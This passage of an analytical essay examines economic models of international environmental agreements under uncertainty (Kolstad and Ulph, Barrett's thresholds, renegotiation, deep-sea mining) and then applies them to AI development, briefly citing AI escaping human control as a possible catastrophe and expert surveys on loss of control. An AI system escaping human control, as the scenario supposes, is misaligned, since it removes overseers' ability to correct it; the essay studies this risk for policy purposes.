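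Ulph and colleagues say that "quite modest" increases in risk aversion overturn the earlier result. The increases in ρ are modest, but the losses in their examples are large. They report expected damage of between 0.34 and 3.4 percent of output, but these figures appear to divide one state's damage by the output of all twenty. In the case just described, if damage is high and eight states sign, each state loses 1.55, which is 2.4 percent of the twenty states' combined output of 65.8 but about 47 percent of an average state's output. Even a mildly cautious government would change its behaviour to avoid losing nearly half its output. The simulations therefore apply more to catastrophic dangers than to ordinary ones.

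Ulph and colleagues raised the fixed income, which makes the same damage less serious. This made the results slightly less sensitive to risk aversion but did not change their pattern.

### Extreme caution and the choice of formula

The same three economists had earlier reached a different conclusion about very cautious states. Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion*, used Endres and Ohl's approach, in which

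utility = average payoff − α × standard deviation of the payoff.

The coefficient α (alpha) measures risk aversion. In the example of twenty states, an uninformed state acts as if the unit damage cost were 0.33 + 0.22α. Uncertainty therefore shrinks the coalition in the same way that more severe damage would. If α is 1, the effective cost is 0.55 and two states sign.

When α exceeds about 3.05, the effective cost is greater than 1, and every state abates without a treaty. The total payoff is then 0, compared with −96 under complete learning. Learning is harmful again because it removes the fear that made the states abate. Finus and colleagues concluded that learning is good for risk-averse states up to this threshold and bad beyond it.

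The threshold depends on an odd feature of the formula, which makes a very cautious state refuse a certain gain because its size is uncertain. Polluting makes a state richer by 0.89 if damage is low and by 0.45 if it is high, yet a very cautious state won't pollute. With the utility function in the later article, a state never turns down an action that leaves it richer whatever happens, so outsiders always pollute. This makes the later result more believable. Endres and Ohl's result for two states may have the same weakness as the formula here, if polluting was the better choice at every level of damage in their model.

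### Does caution explain slow climate diplomacy?

Ulph and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why governments took so long to get from the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 to the Paris Agreement of 2015. On this account, governments were risk-averse and had to know more about climate change before they committed to substantial action.

The simulations show which timing would serve cautious states best, but not that governments delayed for this reason. The basic model also predicts weak agreements when nothing is uncertain, because states prefer to let others do the work. Researchers would need evidence that governments delayed to get better information, and that more cautious governments delayed longer, to separate the two explanations. In 2001, the American president and the European Commission acknowledged the same gaps in the science but drew opposite conclusions about whether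 to wait.

The history does not fit complete learning very well either. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol five years later without knowing how severe the damage would be, and they still did not know in 2015.

The more basic problem is that states in the model pollute only once, so they do no damage while they wait to learn the truth. Ulph and colleagues defend the single period by pointing out that Ulph's earlier two-period model gave results similar to Kolstad and Ulph's. But the states in both models were risk-neutral, so the comparison does not show that risk-averse states should wait while they continue to pollute.

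A small cost of waiting could again make it better to sign without the information. In the example with ρ equal to 2, complete learning is worth only 0.8 percent more to each state than no learning, so waiting would be worse if it cost each state 1 percent of its income. If ρ is 5, the advantage of complete learning falls to about 0.01 percent, because very cautious states care mostly about severe damage, and when damage is severe, two states sign under either timing. The simulations count how often complete learning ranks first but don't measure the size of its advantage, so they cannot by themselves justify delay when harm accumulates.

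## Uncertainty about where a catastrophic threshold lies

In Kolstad and Ulph's model, the twentieth state to pollute does as much harm as the first. Other dangers do little harm up to a threshold and catastrophic harm beyond it. A fish stock that falls below its smallest viable population dies out, and too much debris in low orbit could set off a chain of collisions that makes that part of space unusable. People disagree about whether AI has such a threshold. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) found that fear of a threshold can hold a treaty together if states know where the threshold is, but usually can't if they don't.

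### A game with a known threshold

Barrett begins with a laboratory game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran in 2008. Six players receive €40 each and can pay into a common fund over ten rounds, without talking to one another. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever money they have left. If it falls short, each player has a 90 percent chance of losing that money. A player who pays €20 in total, or nothing, can expect to end up with the following amounts.

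| | The other five pay €20 each | The other five pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Player pays €20 | €20 | €2 |
| Player pays nothing | €4 | €4 |

A player who expects the others to pay does best by paying too, because the fund will fall short otherwise. A player who expects nobody else to pay does best by keeping the money. All six paying and nobody paying are therefore both equilibria, but each player is €16 better off if all six pay. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. In the example of twenty states with γ = 0.11, by contrast, a state gains 0.89 by polluting, no matter what the others do.

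Only five of the ten groups reached €120. Barrett thinks the others failed mainly because they could not communicate, and he argues that they would have succeeded with a treaty. If all six players signed and one then withdrew, the other five could pay €84 between them, so that the target could be met only if the sixth paid the last €36. Paying would leave that player with €4, the same as the expected result of letting the disaster happen, so the player may as well pay. A player who stays in the treaty keeps €20, so nobody wants to withdraw. The argument requires the five to commit before the sixth decides, which Barrett justifies by the customary rule that treaties bind their parties.

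### When the treaty holds

Barrett's climate model adds a catastrophe to the kind of payoff formula that Na and Shin used:

payoff = X − x²/2 − D if total abatement X is below the threshold T.

Here x is a state's own abatement and D is each state's loss from the catastrophe. If X reaches T, the last term disappears. Abatement also reduces ordinary, gradual damage, so each unit of X is worth 1 to every state.

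In Barrett's example there are twenty states and T is 600, so each has to abate by 30. If they all do, each gets 600 − 450 = 150. If they cooperate only against gradual damage, each abates by 20 and gets 400 − 200 − D. Reaching the threshold is therefore worthwhile for the group if D is at least 50.

A single state makes a different comparison. If it drops back to 1, the amount it would choose on its own, while the others abate by 30 each, total abatement is 571 and the catastrophe happens. The state then gets 570.5 − D, so it prefers to do its share only if D is at least 420.5. With N states, and with t standing for each state's share of the threshold (T/N), the two conditions are

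worthwhile for the group: D ≥ (t − N)²/2

worthwhile for each state if the others do their share: D ≥ (t − 1)²/2.

If D is above 420.5, a treaty of all twenty states is self-enforcing, because the catastrophe itself deters them from leaving. If D is between 50 and 420.5, the treaty fails even though every state would be better off with it. A threat by the members to let the catastrophe happen if a state left would not be credible, because whenever D is large enough for the threat to deter a state from leaving, the remaining nineteen would rather avert the catastrophe. Three states could still sign an agreement against gradual damage and abate by 3 each. Total abatement would then be 26, compared with 20 without a treaty and the 600 needed to avert the catastrophe.

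If abatement did nothing except avert the catastrophe, both conditions would become D ≥ 450, and a treaty would succeed whenever it was worth having. In Barrett's formulas, the benefit of reducing gradual damage lowers the loss at which a single state will do its share from 450 to 420.5. It lowers the figure for the group much further, to 50, because the group counts the benefit to all twenty states. Treaties therefore fail when the loss is at least 50 but less than 420.5. Barrett explains this surprising result by arguing that the benefit increases the incentive to leave, but his formulas show the opposite.

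### Not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be

States may know where the threshold is but not how much damage crossing it would do. Barrett's example is the millennium bug, since people knew when the date would change but not how much damage faulty computers would do. Barrett concludes that this uncertainty has no effect on collective action if states are risk-neutral, because they then act on the average loss.

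That conclusion applies to states that never learn the size of the loss. Suppose D is equally likely to be 200 or 800. The average is 500, so the treaty holds and the states avert the catastrophe whether D turns out to be 200 or 800. If they learn D before joining, the treaty fails when D is 200, although averting the catastrophe would still be worthwhile. But if D is equally likely to be 100 or 700, the average is 400 and uninformed states let the catastrophe happen. The treaty would hold if they learned that D is 700. Knowing the size of the loss can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the average is below or above 420.5.

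### Not knowing where the threshold is

Scientists are often unsure where the threshold lies. Barrett cites research by Johan Rockström and colleagues, who placed the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air.

Suppose D is 500 and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 500 and 700. If the states cooperated fully, they would abate by 700 in total, or 35 each, to be certain of avoiding catastrophe. A state that cut its abatement from 35 to 34 would save 34.5 in costs. It would lose 1 from greater gradual damage, and the chance of catastrophe would rise by half a percentage point, an expected loss to it of 2.5. It therefore cuts back, and so do the others, until each abates by 1 and the catastrophe is certain.

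If the states knew that the threshold was 600, cutting abatement from 30 to 29 would save 29.5 and cost 501. Barrett points out that uncertainty about the threshold can make states want to abate more but actually abate less.

The width of the range matters a great deal. The following table gives the smallest loss per state at which a fully cooperating group would remove all risk, and at which no state would then want to cut back.

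| Where the threshold lies | Group removes all risk | No state cuts back |
|---|---|---|
| At 600 | 50 | 420.5 |
| Between 590 and 610 | 55 | 590 |
| Between 550 and 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| Between 500 and 700 | 150 | 6,800 |

These figures follow from Barrett's equations for how much states would abate together and alone, but some of his published figures differ. For the range from 590 to 610, he reports that a state needs to fear a loss of 8,703, whereas his equations give 590. His figure is much too high, because a state facing that loss would be willing to abate by up to 436, and safety requires only 30.5. His conclusion holds for wide ranges, but slight uncertainty about the threshold does much less damage than he suggests.

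Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Players who knew the threshold almost always averted disaster, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold. Their later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found a dividing line between narrow ranges of possible thresholds, where groups succeeded, and wide ranges, where they failed.

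The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that the world should spend almost anything to reduce the risk of catastrophe if the probability of a catastrophe does not fall fast enough as its size increases. Barrett found that the probability of extreme thresholds makes little difference when states are risk-neutral, whereas Weitzman assumed extreme aversion to risk. Barrett adds that on Weitzman's assumptions a treaty would be unnecessary, because every state would make enormous efforts by itself.

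States that differ may respond differently even to a known threshold. Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues (2020), in *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions*, confirmed that thresholds can produce large stable coalitions among unlike regions. The potential for cooperation was greatest when the threshold lay between 2.5 and 3 degrees of warming. Europe, the United States and China were often pivotal, because the other regions would give up ambitious cuts if one of them stayed out. Regions that were not pivotal were more likely to free-ride.

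### When pollution raises the risk

A catastrophe may also have no sharp threshold, only a probability that rises with pollution. Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2015), in *International Environmental Agreements under Endogenous Uncertainty*, studied a two-period model in which pollution in the first period makes damage more likely to shift to a higher level in the second. This risk is endogenous, meaning that its probability depends on what the states do, whereas they cannot change the probability of an exogenous risk.

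Nkuiya and colleagues found that an endogenous risk may increase participation, and that full cooperation is possible only with such a risk. They argue that if the shift in damage is large enough, the model resolves the puzzle of why stable coalitions are so small. They also compared fixed membership, where states decide once for both periods, with variable membership, where they decide again in the second. Variable membership led to less accumulated pollution in the first period and more in the second.

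In the example of twenty states, full cooperation becomes possible if γ is 0.11 and each state that pollutes now has a separate 10 percent chance of triggering a shift that will cost every state 15 later. If all the others abate, a state that pollutes gains 0.89 now and expects to lose 1.5 later, so it abates too. If the other nineteen pollute, the shift is already 86 percent likely. If the last state also pollutes, it raises that probability by only 1.4 percentage points and its own expected loss by 0.20, which is less than the 0.89 it gains, so it pollutes.

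The states therefore face a coordination problem, with an expected payoff of 0 each if all abate and −14.4 if all pollute. A treaty signed by all twenty is stable, because a member that left would still do best to abate and so would gain nothing. An agreement of three, with the other seventeen polluting, is also stable, so full cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If the risk were exogenous, no state could lower it by abating. Polluting would again bring each state 0.89, and ten would sign, as they do when there is no risk of a shift.

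A risk that rises with pollution does not always enlarge the coalition. If each polluting state adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a shift that harms every state by 22, the expected harm from each unit of pollution rises from 0.11 to 0.33, and the stable coalition shrinks from ten members to four. Full cooperation was possible in the other case because the first polluter added much more to the risk than the twentieth, so each state had a strong reason of its own to abate if the others did.

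Results for fisheries are also mixed. Miller and Nkuiya (2016), in *Coalition formation in fisheries with potential regime shift*, found that an exogenous threat of slower growth in fish stocks may enlarge a coalition, while an exogenous threat of total collapse may break one up and lead its former members to catch more. With an endogenous threat, coalitions of more than two members could be stable, and sometimes even full cooperation could be. But a larger shift could also coincide with a smaller coalition.

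### When knowledge helps

Kolstad and Ulph found that learning usually leaves states worse off, yet states in Barrett's model need to know the threshold to avoid disaster. The two results are compatible because a threshold that could lie anywhere in a wide range creates almost the same incentives as the linear model. Within that range, each unit of pollution adds the same amount to the probability of catastrophe and so causes the same expected harm. With a range of 200 and a loss of 500, the expected harm to each state is 2.5 per unit, too little to justify the deep cuts needed for safety.

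When states in the linear model learn γ, one constant harm per unit replaces another, so they still want to pollute and only the number of signatories changes. Learning where a threshold lies concentrates the harm at one point, where a single state's restraint can decide whether the catastrophe happens. In the example, catastrophe is certain if the states don't know the threshold. If they learned it before joining, they would meet Barrett's condition for a treaty of all twenty at any threshold up to 652, which covers about three quarters of the range.

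The effect of information about the probability of a catastrophic shift also depends on whether states can change that probability. If the risk is exogenous, news that a shift is likely gives states no reason to abate unless pollution would do more harm after the shift. If the risk is endogenous, evidence that pollution causes the shift can persuade a state to abate, provided enough others do too.

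States may not need to find the threshold if they already know a safe level. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, modelled users of a resource that renews itself fully but collapses for good if their total use exceeds an unknown threshold. Users who raise the total learn only whether they have crossed the threshold. A level of use that has proved safe stays safe, so it can serve as a known limit even though the threshold may be higher. In the 2015 draft, Diekert found that users can coordinate on keeping to such a limit, but may also exhaust the resource at once if each expects the others to. In Barrett's model, however, staying at the current level of pollution would bring catastrophe, so states have to make expensive cuts without knowing how much is enough.

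Barrett hopes better science could narrow the range in which the threshold might lie. One possible warning sign is "critical slowing down", in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Tests for this slowing can miss real thresholds and detect ones that do not exist. They also work only when the threshold is close, and by then states would have to cut pollution quickly and at great cost. A treaty could then hold only if the catastrophe were bad enough to make every state willing to pay that cost.

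## Keeping an agreement together once the facts come out

A state that signs an agreement under uncertainty may regret it when the facts come out. Most of the models so far set this problem aside, because states that join before learning can't withdraw afterwards. Real treaties usually let members withdraw, and a government that stays in can stop complying. An early agreement therefore does lasting good only if its members still want to keep it once they know how it affects them.

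### A condition that must hold twice

Economists call the requirement that a state do at least as well inside an agreement as outside it a participation constraint. Before learning, the constraint applies to averages:

average payoff inside ≥ average payoff outside.

After learning, it has to hold again in the case that has turned out to be true:

payoff inside, in this case ≥ payoff outside, in this case.

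A state that would stay in an agreement in every possible case would also sign it in advance. The reverse isn't always true, because the good cases can outweigh the bad ones on average even if the state would leave in the bad ones. Na and Shin's three countries show this difference when they sign before they know their stakes and learn them before they abate.

| | Payoff inside | Payoff outside |
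|---|---|---|
| Average, before learning | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Stake proves to be 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Stake proves to be 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Stake proves to be 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

All three are content to sign. The country that then learns its stake is 0.20 would gain 0.24 by leaving.

Shared uncertainty can have the same effect. In the example of twenty states with a 90 percent chance that γ is 0.11, ten states may sign before they learn its value. If γ proves to be 0.55, the case where abatement does the most good, each member gets −5.5 but could get −5.05 by leaving. If nothing stops them, members leave one after another until two remain, and the total payoff falls from −100 to −180.

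Binding the members is not always better, though. If states can join and leave freely after learning, the result is the same as under complete learning. In the example, this is worse than binding ten states when the chance of low damage is 90 percent, but better than binding two when it is 50 percent.

### Joining once or deciding again

Ulph's *Stable International Environmental Agreements with a Stock Pollutant, Uncertainty and Learning* uses a two-period model to compare fixed membership, where states join once for both periods, with variable membership, where they decide again in the second. Pollution accumulates, and the damage depends on the total at the end of the second period. If states learn whether damage is high or low, they learn it between the two periods.

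Ulph found that with fixed membership, learning does not reduce the number of members or the total payoff unless the expected damage and its variance are both high. With variable membership, learning raises membership in the second period but lowers the total payoff.

The result for variable membership matches what Kolstad and Ulph later found for complete learning. Future learning does not affect who joins in the first period, because each unit of pollution does the same damage however much has already built up. In *International environmental agreements, uncertainty and learning*, Ulph let the damage per unit depend on the accumulated stock and found that future learning still had almost no effect on current membership.

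The result for fixed membership is harder to reconcile with the later work. Kolstad and Ulph describe partial learning as the one-period equivalent of fixed membership, yet they find that partial learning usually gives the worst outcome. The two cases are only loosely equivalent, because states with fixed membership also act once before they learn anything.

Suppose Kolstad and Ulph's payoff formula applies in each of two equal periods, and γ is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.36. In the one-period model with partial learning, only three states sign. A fourth would leave because the other three would still abate if damage proved high. With two periods and fixed membership, the fourth stays. If it left, the other three would not abate in the first period, when γ is still unknown and its expected value is 0.33. The leaver would lose 0.32 in that period and an expected 0.10 in the second, from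 the chance that damage proves low. This total of 0.42 exceeds its expected gain of 0.32 from the chance that damage proves high.

The next table gives the results for three pairs of equally likely values, all with fixed membership.

| Possible values of γ | Members, no learning | Members, learning | Total payoff, no learning | Total payoff, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.08 | 0 | 13 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
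| 0.30 or 0.36 | 4 | 4 | −179.2 | −179.2 |
| 0.11 or 0.55 | 4 | 4 or 2 | −179.2 | −181.6 or −214 |

The example reproduces Ulph's pattern. When expected damage is low, uninformed states have no reason to abate, and learning lets thirteen of them abate if damage proves high. When the two possible damage values are close together, learning changes nothing. Learning does harm when expected damage is large and the values are far apart.

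Kolstad and Ulph's assumptions exclude the two harmless cases, one because a γ of 0.01 is below their lower limit and the other because γ values of 0.30 and 0.33 give coalitions of the same size. The remaining cases look much like Ulph's exception, so the two results probably conflict less than they seem to.

In *International environmental agreements with a stock pollutant, uncertainty and learning*, Ulph (2002) also found that variable membership gives a higher total payoff than fixed membership for most parameter values. Fixed membership does better if at least as many signatories abate in each period and in each case. This happens for 20 percent of parameter values without learning and for only 2 percent with it. When γ is 0.11 or 0.55, variable membership with learning gives a total payoff of −185.6 (−89.6 in the first period and −96 in the second). Fixed membership does slightly better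 if four states sign and much worse if two do.

### When the evidence arrives gradually

Countries in these models learn the whole truth at once. In *A Dynamic Game of Emissions Pollution with Uncertainty and Learning* (Masoudi, Santugini and Zaccour, 2015), countries have no treaty and learn a little in each period. They don't know how much of their pollution nature will absorb, but they observe the stock of pollution and revise their beliefs.

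Total emissions are lower when countries expect to go on learning than when they treat today's beliefs as final, because persistent pollution does damage year after year. Suppose that a tenth of the stock decays each year, that natural processes leave either 50 or 90 percent of the rest, and that countries discount the future by 5 percent a year. Over time, a unit of pollution then does either 0.83 or 3.71 times its annual damage, or 2.27 on average. A country that assumes 70 percent will remain calculates 1.66 instead, so it pollutes too much. Masoudi and colleagues found that if one country becomes more optimistic, it emits more and the others emit less, but total emissions rise.

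Uncertainty can also make it easier to keep an agreement going. Mohr (2014), in *Three Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, studied countries that interact repeatedly and punish any country that stops cooperating, but only with punishments that the countries would not all prefer to call off. When the benefits of abatement are uncertain, a country that breaks the agreement expects to lose more from the punishment, so even fairly impatient countries can sustain full cooperation. Research that reduces the uncertainty tends to make full cooperation harder to sustain.

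### Short terms and their price

If members may want to leave after learning the facts, they can agree for a limited time and then renegotiate. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models two risk-averse states that can find out how an agreement divides its benefits only by trying it. Suppose the agreement brings them 10 a year in total, and one will get 8 and the other 2, but neither knows which. Each state's expected share is 5, but if both have a ρ of 1, as in the earlier discussion of risk aversion, each values the gamble at only 4.

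If they sign for one year, see who has gained and then agree on an even split, each is sure of 5 in the second year. A short term is therefore worthwhile if renegotiating costs each state less than 1. The expiry date is essential, because a state that was getting 8 under a permanent treaty would have no reason to reopen it. The example assumes the states' bargaining power has not changed in the meantime.

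Short terms are less useful when chance events also affect the results. After a bad year, a government may not be able to tell whether the treaty or bad luck was to blame. It would then go through a new negotiation without knowing much more than it did the first time.

Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When it came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons could not be sure how it would affect their security or their civil nuclear industries. The treaty provided for reviews every five years and for a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members made it permanent.

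In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested the argument on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to set an end date when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less likely when setting one was costly. Her later chapter *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that over 80 percent of the economic agreements in her sample have an end date, as do just over half of the environmental ones. This evidence supports her account of why states choose short terms, but it does not show how many agreements would have collapsed without them.

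*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes a drawback of renegotiation that Koremenos's model omits. Countries that expect to renegotiate soon have less reason to invest in clean technology, because a country that has built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, and the others will press it to accept a lower limit next time. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can reduce investment so much that a series of short agreements leaves everyone worse off than having no agreement.

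A long agreement postpones the next round of bargaining but locks in limits that may turn out to be wrong. In Harstad's model, the loss from setting limits before an unpredictable change in the pollution stock is cσ²/2, where c measures how steeply damage rises and σ is the typical size of the change, so doubling σ quadruples the loss. The best agreement is therefore shorter when uncertainty is greater. It is longer when technology lasts longer or spreads easily to other countries.

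Harstad also describes a way to revise limits without weakening the incentive to invest. The members first agree on very strict limits, which stay in force unless everyone accepts new ones. After they have invested and learned more, they renegotiate and relax the limits. A country that has invested little will badly need a deal and have to accept poor terms, so every country has reason to invest beforehand. To outsiders, relaxing the limits would look like governments breaking their promises. The approach depends on the strict limits really applying if the talks fail.

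Short terms may even help recruit members. If a country stays out, the others can sign a brief agreement and try to include it next time. The hold-up problem in a brief agreement harms every country, including the one that stayed out, so more countries join from the start. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

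### Duties that depend on the findings

States can avoid renegotiation if they write their response to future evidence into the treaty. Harstad finds that if an outside body could verify each change in the pollution stock, the best agreement would last forever, with limits that adjust to those changes by a formula. Some proposals for AI agreements similarly specify evidence that would trigger new obligations.

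Such duties alone can't keep all three of Na and Shin's countries in the agreement once one learns it has little to gain, although payments between the countries could. The countries could agree in advance that whichever proves to have the smallest stake will abate less. But if total abatement is to stay at 3, the country with a stake of 0.20 will remain only if it has to abate no more than 0.72, and the limits for the other two are 1.03 and 1.23. These limits add up to 2.98, just short of 3, and no other total works either.

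But the duties come so close that a very small loss from leaving would close the gap. If leaving lowered a country's payoff by just 0.01, duties of 0.73, 1.04 and 1.23 would hold the agreement together. With equal duties, leaving would have to lower it by 0.24. However, with unequal duties the countries no longer make the cuts where they are cheapest, so the total payoff falls from 1.50 to 1.44.

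This solution requires the countries to agree on each one's stake, and, like side payments, it gives each country a reason to understate its own. The members also have to decide in advance who will make the finding and what will count as evidence. If they choose the wrong measure, the treaty's terms may depend on something that no longer matters.

### Escape clauses and exit penalties

An escape clause lets a member suspend a duty for a time without leaving the agreement. It works well when a misfortune strikes one country, because the others can carry on, but badly when every member receives the same bad news. In the example of twenty states, all ten members would want to use the clause if γ proved to be 0.55, and the agreement would fail when they needed it most. A government that uses the clause must also give something up, or governments will invoke it whenever a duty becomes inconvenient.

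Withdrawal penalties work in the opposite way. A penalty of 0.45 would keep the ten states in the agreement after they learned that damage was high. But it would not persuade ten states to sign if high and low damage were equally likely, because it applies only to states that have already joined.

A penalty for leaving can also deter countries from joining. Suppose the countries in Na and Shin's model have a risk aversion, ρ, of 1 and their payoffs are their whole income. Each values a treaty it can never leave at 0.36 and staying out at 0.47, so they stay out. Risk-neutral countries would sign the same treaty.

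Richardson and Staehler considered agreements that a state might abandon because of unexpected changes in its domestic politics. They found that the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation. The best agreement always falls short of full cooperation, but it is still demanding enough that a state might leave.

International law already discourages states from using new facts as an excuse for not complying with a treaty. It interprets claims of changed circumstances narrowly, and usually treats a state that stops complying on its own as having broken the treaty (Helfer 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). A government that wants to be able to respond to new evidence therefore needs a treaty clause that allows this.

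### Who would mine the seabed?

Negotiations over deep-sea mining tested several of these devices. In the 1960s, companies became interested in manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970, and a conference on the law of the sea began work in 1973.

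Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, so nobody knew how much it would cost or when it would become profitable. But governments had a good idea of their own interests. The United States, Japan and several western European countries had the companies most likely to do the mining. Canada, Chile, Zaire and Zambia produced some of the same metals on land and feared the competition. Most developing countries lacked the technology and money to mine, and wanted an international body to do it on their behalf.

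In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, backed a compromise under which a company that wanted to mine the seabed would propose two sites of equal value. A new International Seabed Authority would choose one to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise, and the applicant would get the other. The rule deliberately created a small veil of uncertainty, because the applicant did not know which site it would keep and so had a reason to propose two good ones.

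The delegates also disagreed about how profitable mining would be, and they settled on charges that depended on how profitable it turned out to be. One option in the final text gave the Authority between 35 and 70 percent of a mine's net proceeds, with a higher share for mines that earned a higher return.

Other terms reflected interests that were already clear. The treaty limited seabed production to protect mines on land and required companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise. It also provided for a review conference fifteen years after commercial mining began. If the conference could not agree on changes within five years, three quarters of the members could eventually impose them on the rest.

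Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and ordered a review of the draft. He objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology, the lack of American influence over decisions, and the possibility that amendments could bind the United States without its consent. The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and, like Britain and West Germany, did not sign. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would still follow the convention's rules on navigation, so it got much of the benefit without joining.

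Metal prices then stayed low, and companies lost interest. By 1990 few people expected mining to start before the next century, and the UN secretary-general opened talks on changing the seabed rules. The talks became urgent in November 1993, when Guyana became the sixtieth state to ratify the convention. The convention would now come into force a year later. Almost all of the sixty were developing countries, and they faced running the new Authority without most of the industrial countries' money.

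In July 1994 governments agreed on a revision. It removed the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also took away the review conference's power to impose changes, let the main groups of states block decisions, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany, Japan and Britain joined within a few years. President Bill Clinton signed the revision, but three decades later the Senate had still not approved the treaty.

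The case gives little support to the idea that uncertainty makes governments fair. Governments did not know how much the minerals were worth, but they knew which countries could mine them and which would suffer from the competition, and they bargained hard over both. The United States refused because a new government judged the same draft differently, not because it had learned something new about its stake in the minerals. More geological research would not have removed the risk of such a change. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018) shows that the prospect of a change of government can either help negotiations succeed or cause them to fail.

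Learning seems to have helped in the end. Once mining looked distant, developing countries gave up less by dropping the rules that Reagan disliked, and industrial countries risked less by joining. The end of the Cold War and a wider turn towards free markets also made agreement easier, so it is unclear from this case how much the news about mining mattered by itself. The effect of learning also depended on the news being disappointing. If the nodules had proved very profitable in the 1980s, the mining companies' governments would have had more reason to stay out of the agreement and let the companies mine under national laws.

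The treaty's revision clause was one of the obstacles to joining it, because the review conference could have changed a member's obligations without its consent. In Koremenos's model, by contrast, states renegotiate by mutual consent. The 1994 revision also succeeded by consent, before mining or the review had begun.

The revision also dropped the detailed scale of charges before anyone had paid them, and left the Authority to set charges later under general principles. The rule of two sites survived. It did not depend on forecasting metal prices or knowing which country's company would apply, so nobody had a reason to reopen it when the original forecasts proved wrong.

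## What is uncertain about AI risk, and who shares the uncertainty

Where states in the climate models decide whether to pollute, states developing AI decide whether to push ahead with systems that might cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. A government could hold back by stopping its companies from training more powerful systems, delaying the release of those systems or slowing the pace from one generation to the next. As with pollution, the state that pushes ahead gets most of the benefit and everyone shares the danger. But only a few states can build the most advanced systems, they disagree about the danger, and some of the evidence about it comes only from building those systems.

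### What γ would measure

For a possible catastrophe, the unit damage cost, γ, is the probability of catastrophe that one state adds by pushing ahead, times the loss to each state, divided by what a state gains by pushing ahead. Suppose each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gains 10 by pushing ahead. If each state that pushes ahead adds 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the expected harm to each state is 3 and γ is 0.3. If it adds 12 points, γ is 1.2. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured γ for AI.

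Uncertainty about the danger is mostly shared, because a system that nobody can control threatens its makers as well as their rivals. Uncertainty about the benefits is distributional, because governments can't be sure which of them will lead or whose companies will profit. States with different benefits have different values of γ even if a catastrophe would hurt them equally. With an added risk of 3 points, a state that gains 10 by pushing ahead has a γ of 0.3, and a state that gains 2.5 has a γ of 1.2.

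A discovery can change both the danger and the benefits. If a new method makes AI more capable, the expected harm might rise from 3 to 6 and the benefit from 10 to 20. The ratio γ would stay at 0.3, so states would have no more reason to hold back. Evidence that developers are losing control of their systems would raise γ, because it increases the expected harm without increasing the benefit.

The harm from learning that Kolstad and Ulph found requires at least three states. If only two could build dangerous systems, say the United States and China, the model's limits would put γ between 0.5 and 1. Both would then sign a treaty at any value of γ, because neither would hold back without the other, so learning γ would not change who joined. However, the model assumes that states keep the treaties they sign, and each rival may doubt that the other would.

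### How far experts disagree

Governments have tried to assess the evidence together. More than a hundred experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, and twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. But the experts' views on how likely humans are to lose control of AI "vary widely", according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

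Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of AI risk in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. An older survey estimated a 31 percent chance of a much broader category, bad or extremely bad outcomes. The researchers in the large survey answered in 2023, so their answers show how divided they were before they saw the AI systems of the past three years.

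With the invented stakes above, a state would hold back on its own if its work added more than 10 percentage points to the risk. The surveys asked about the total chance of disaster, whoever causes it, but γ depends on how much one state adds. The surveys therefore don't show that about half the field thinks γ is above 1. Two experts might both put the total at 20 percent and still disagree about γ, because one thinks every developer adds to the danger and the other thinks somebody will build the fatal system anyway.

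### Racing without knowing who is ahead

The best-known formal work on uncertainty in AI races concerns who leads, which is a distributional question. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

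A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all of them are behind a veil of uncertainty. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows everyone's. For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

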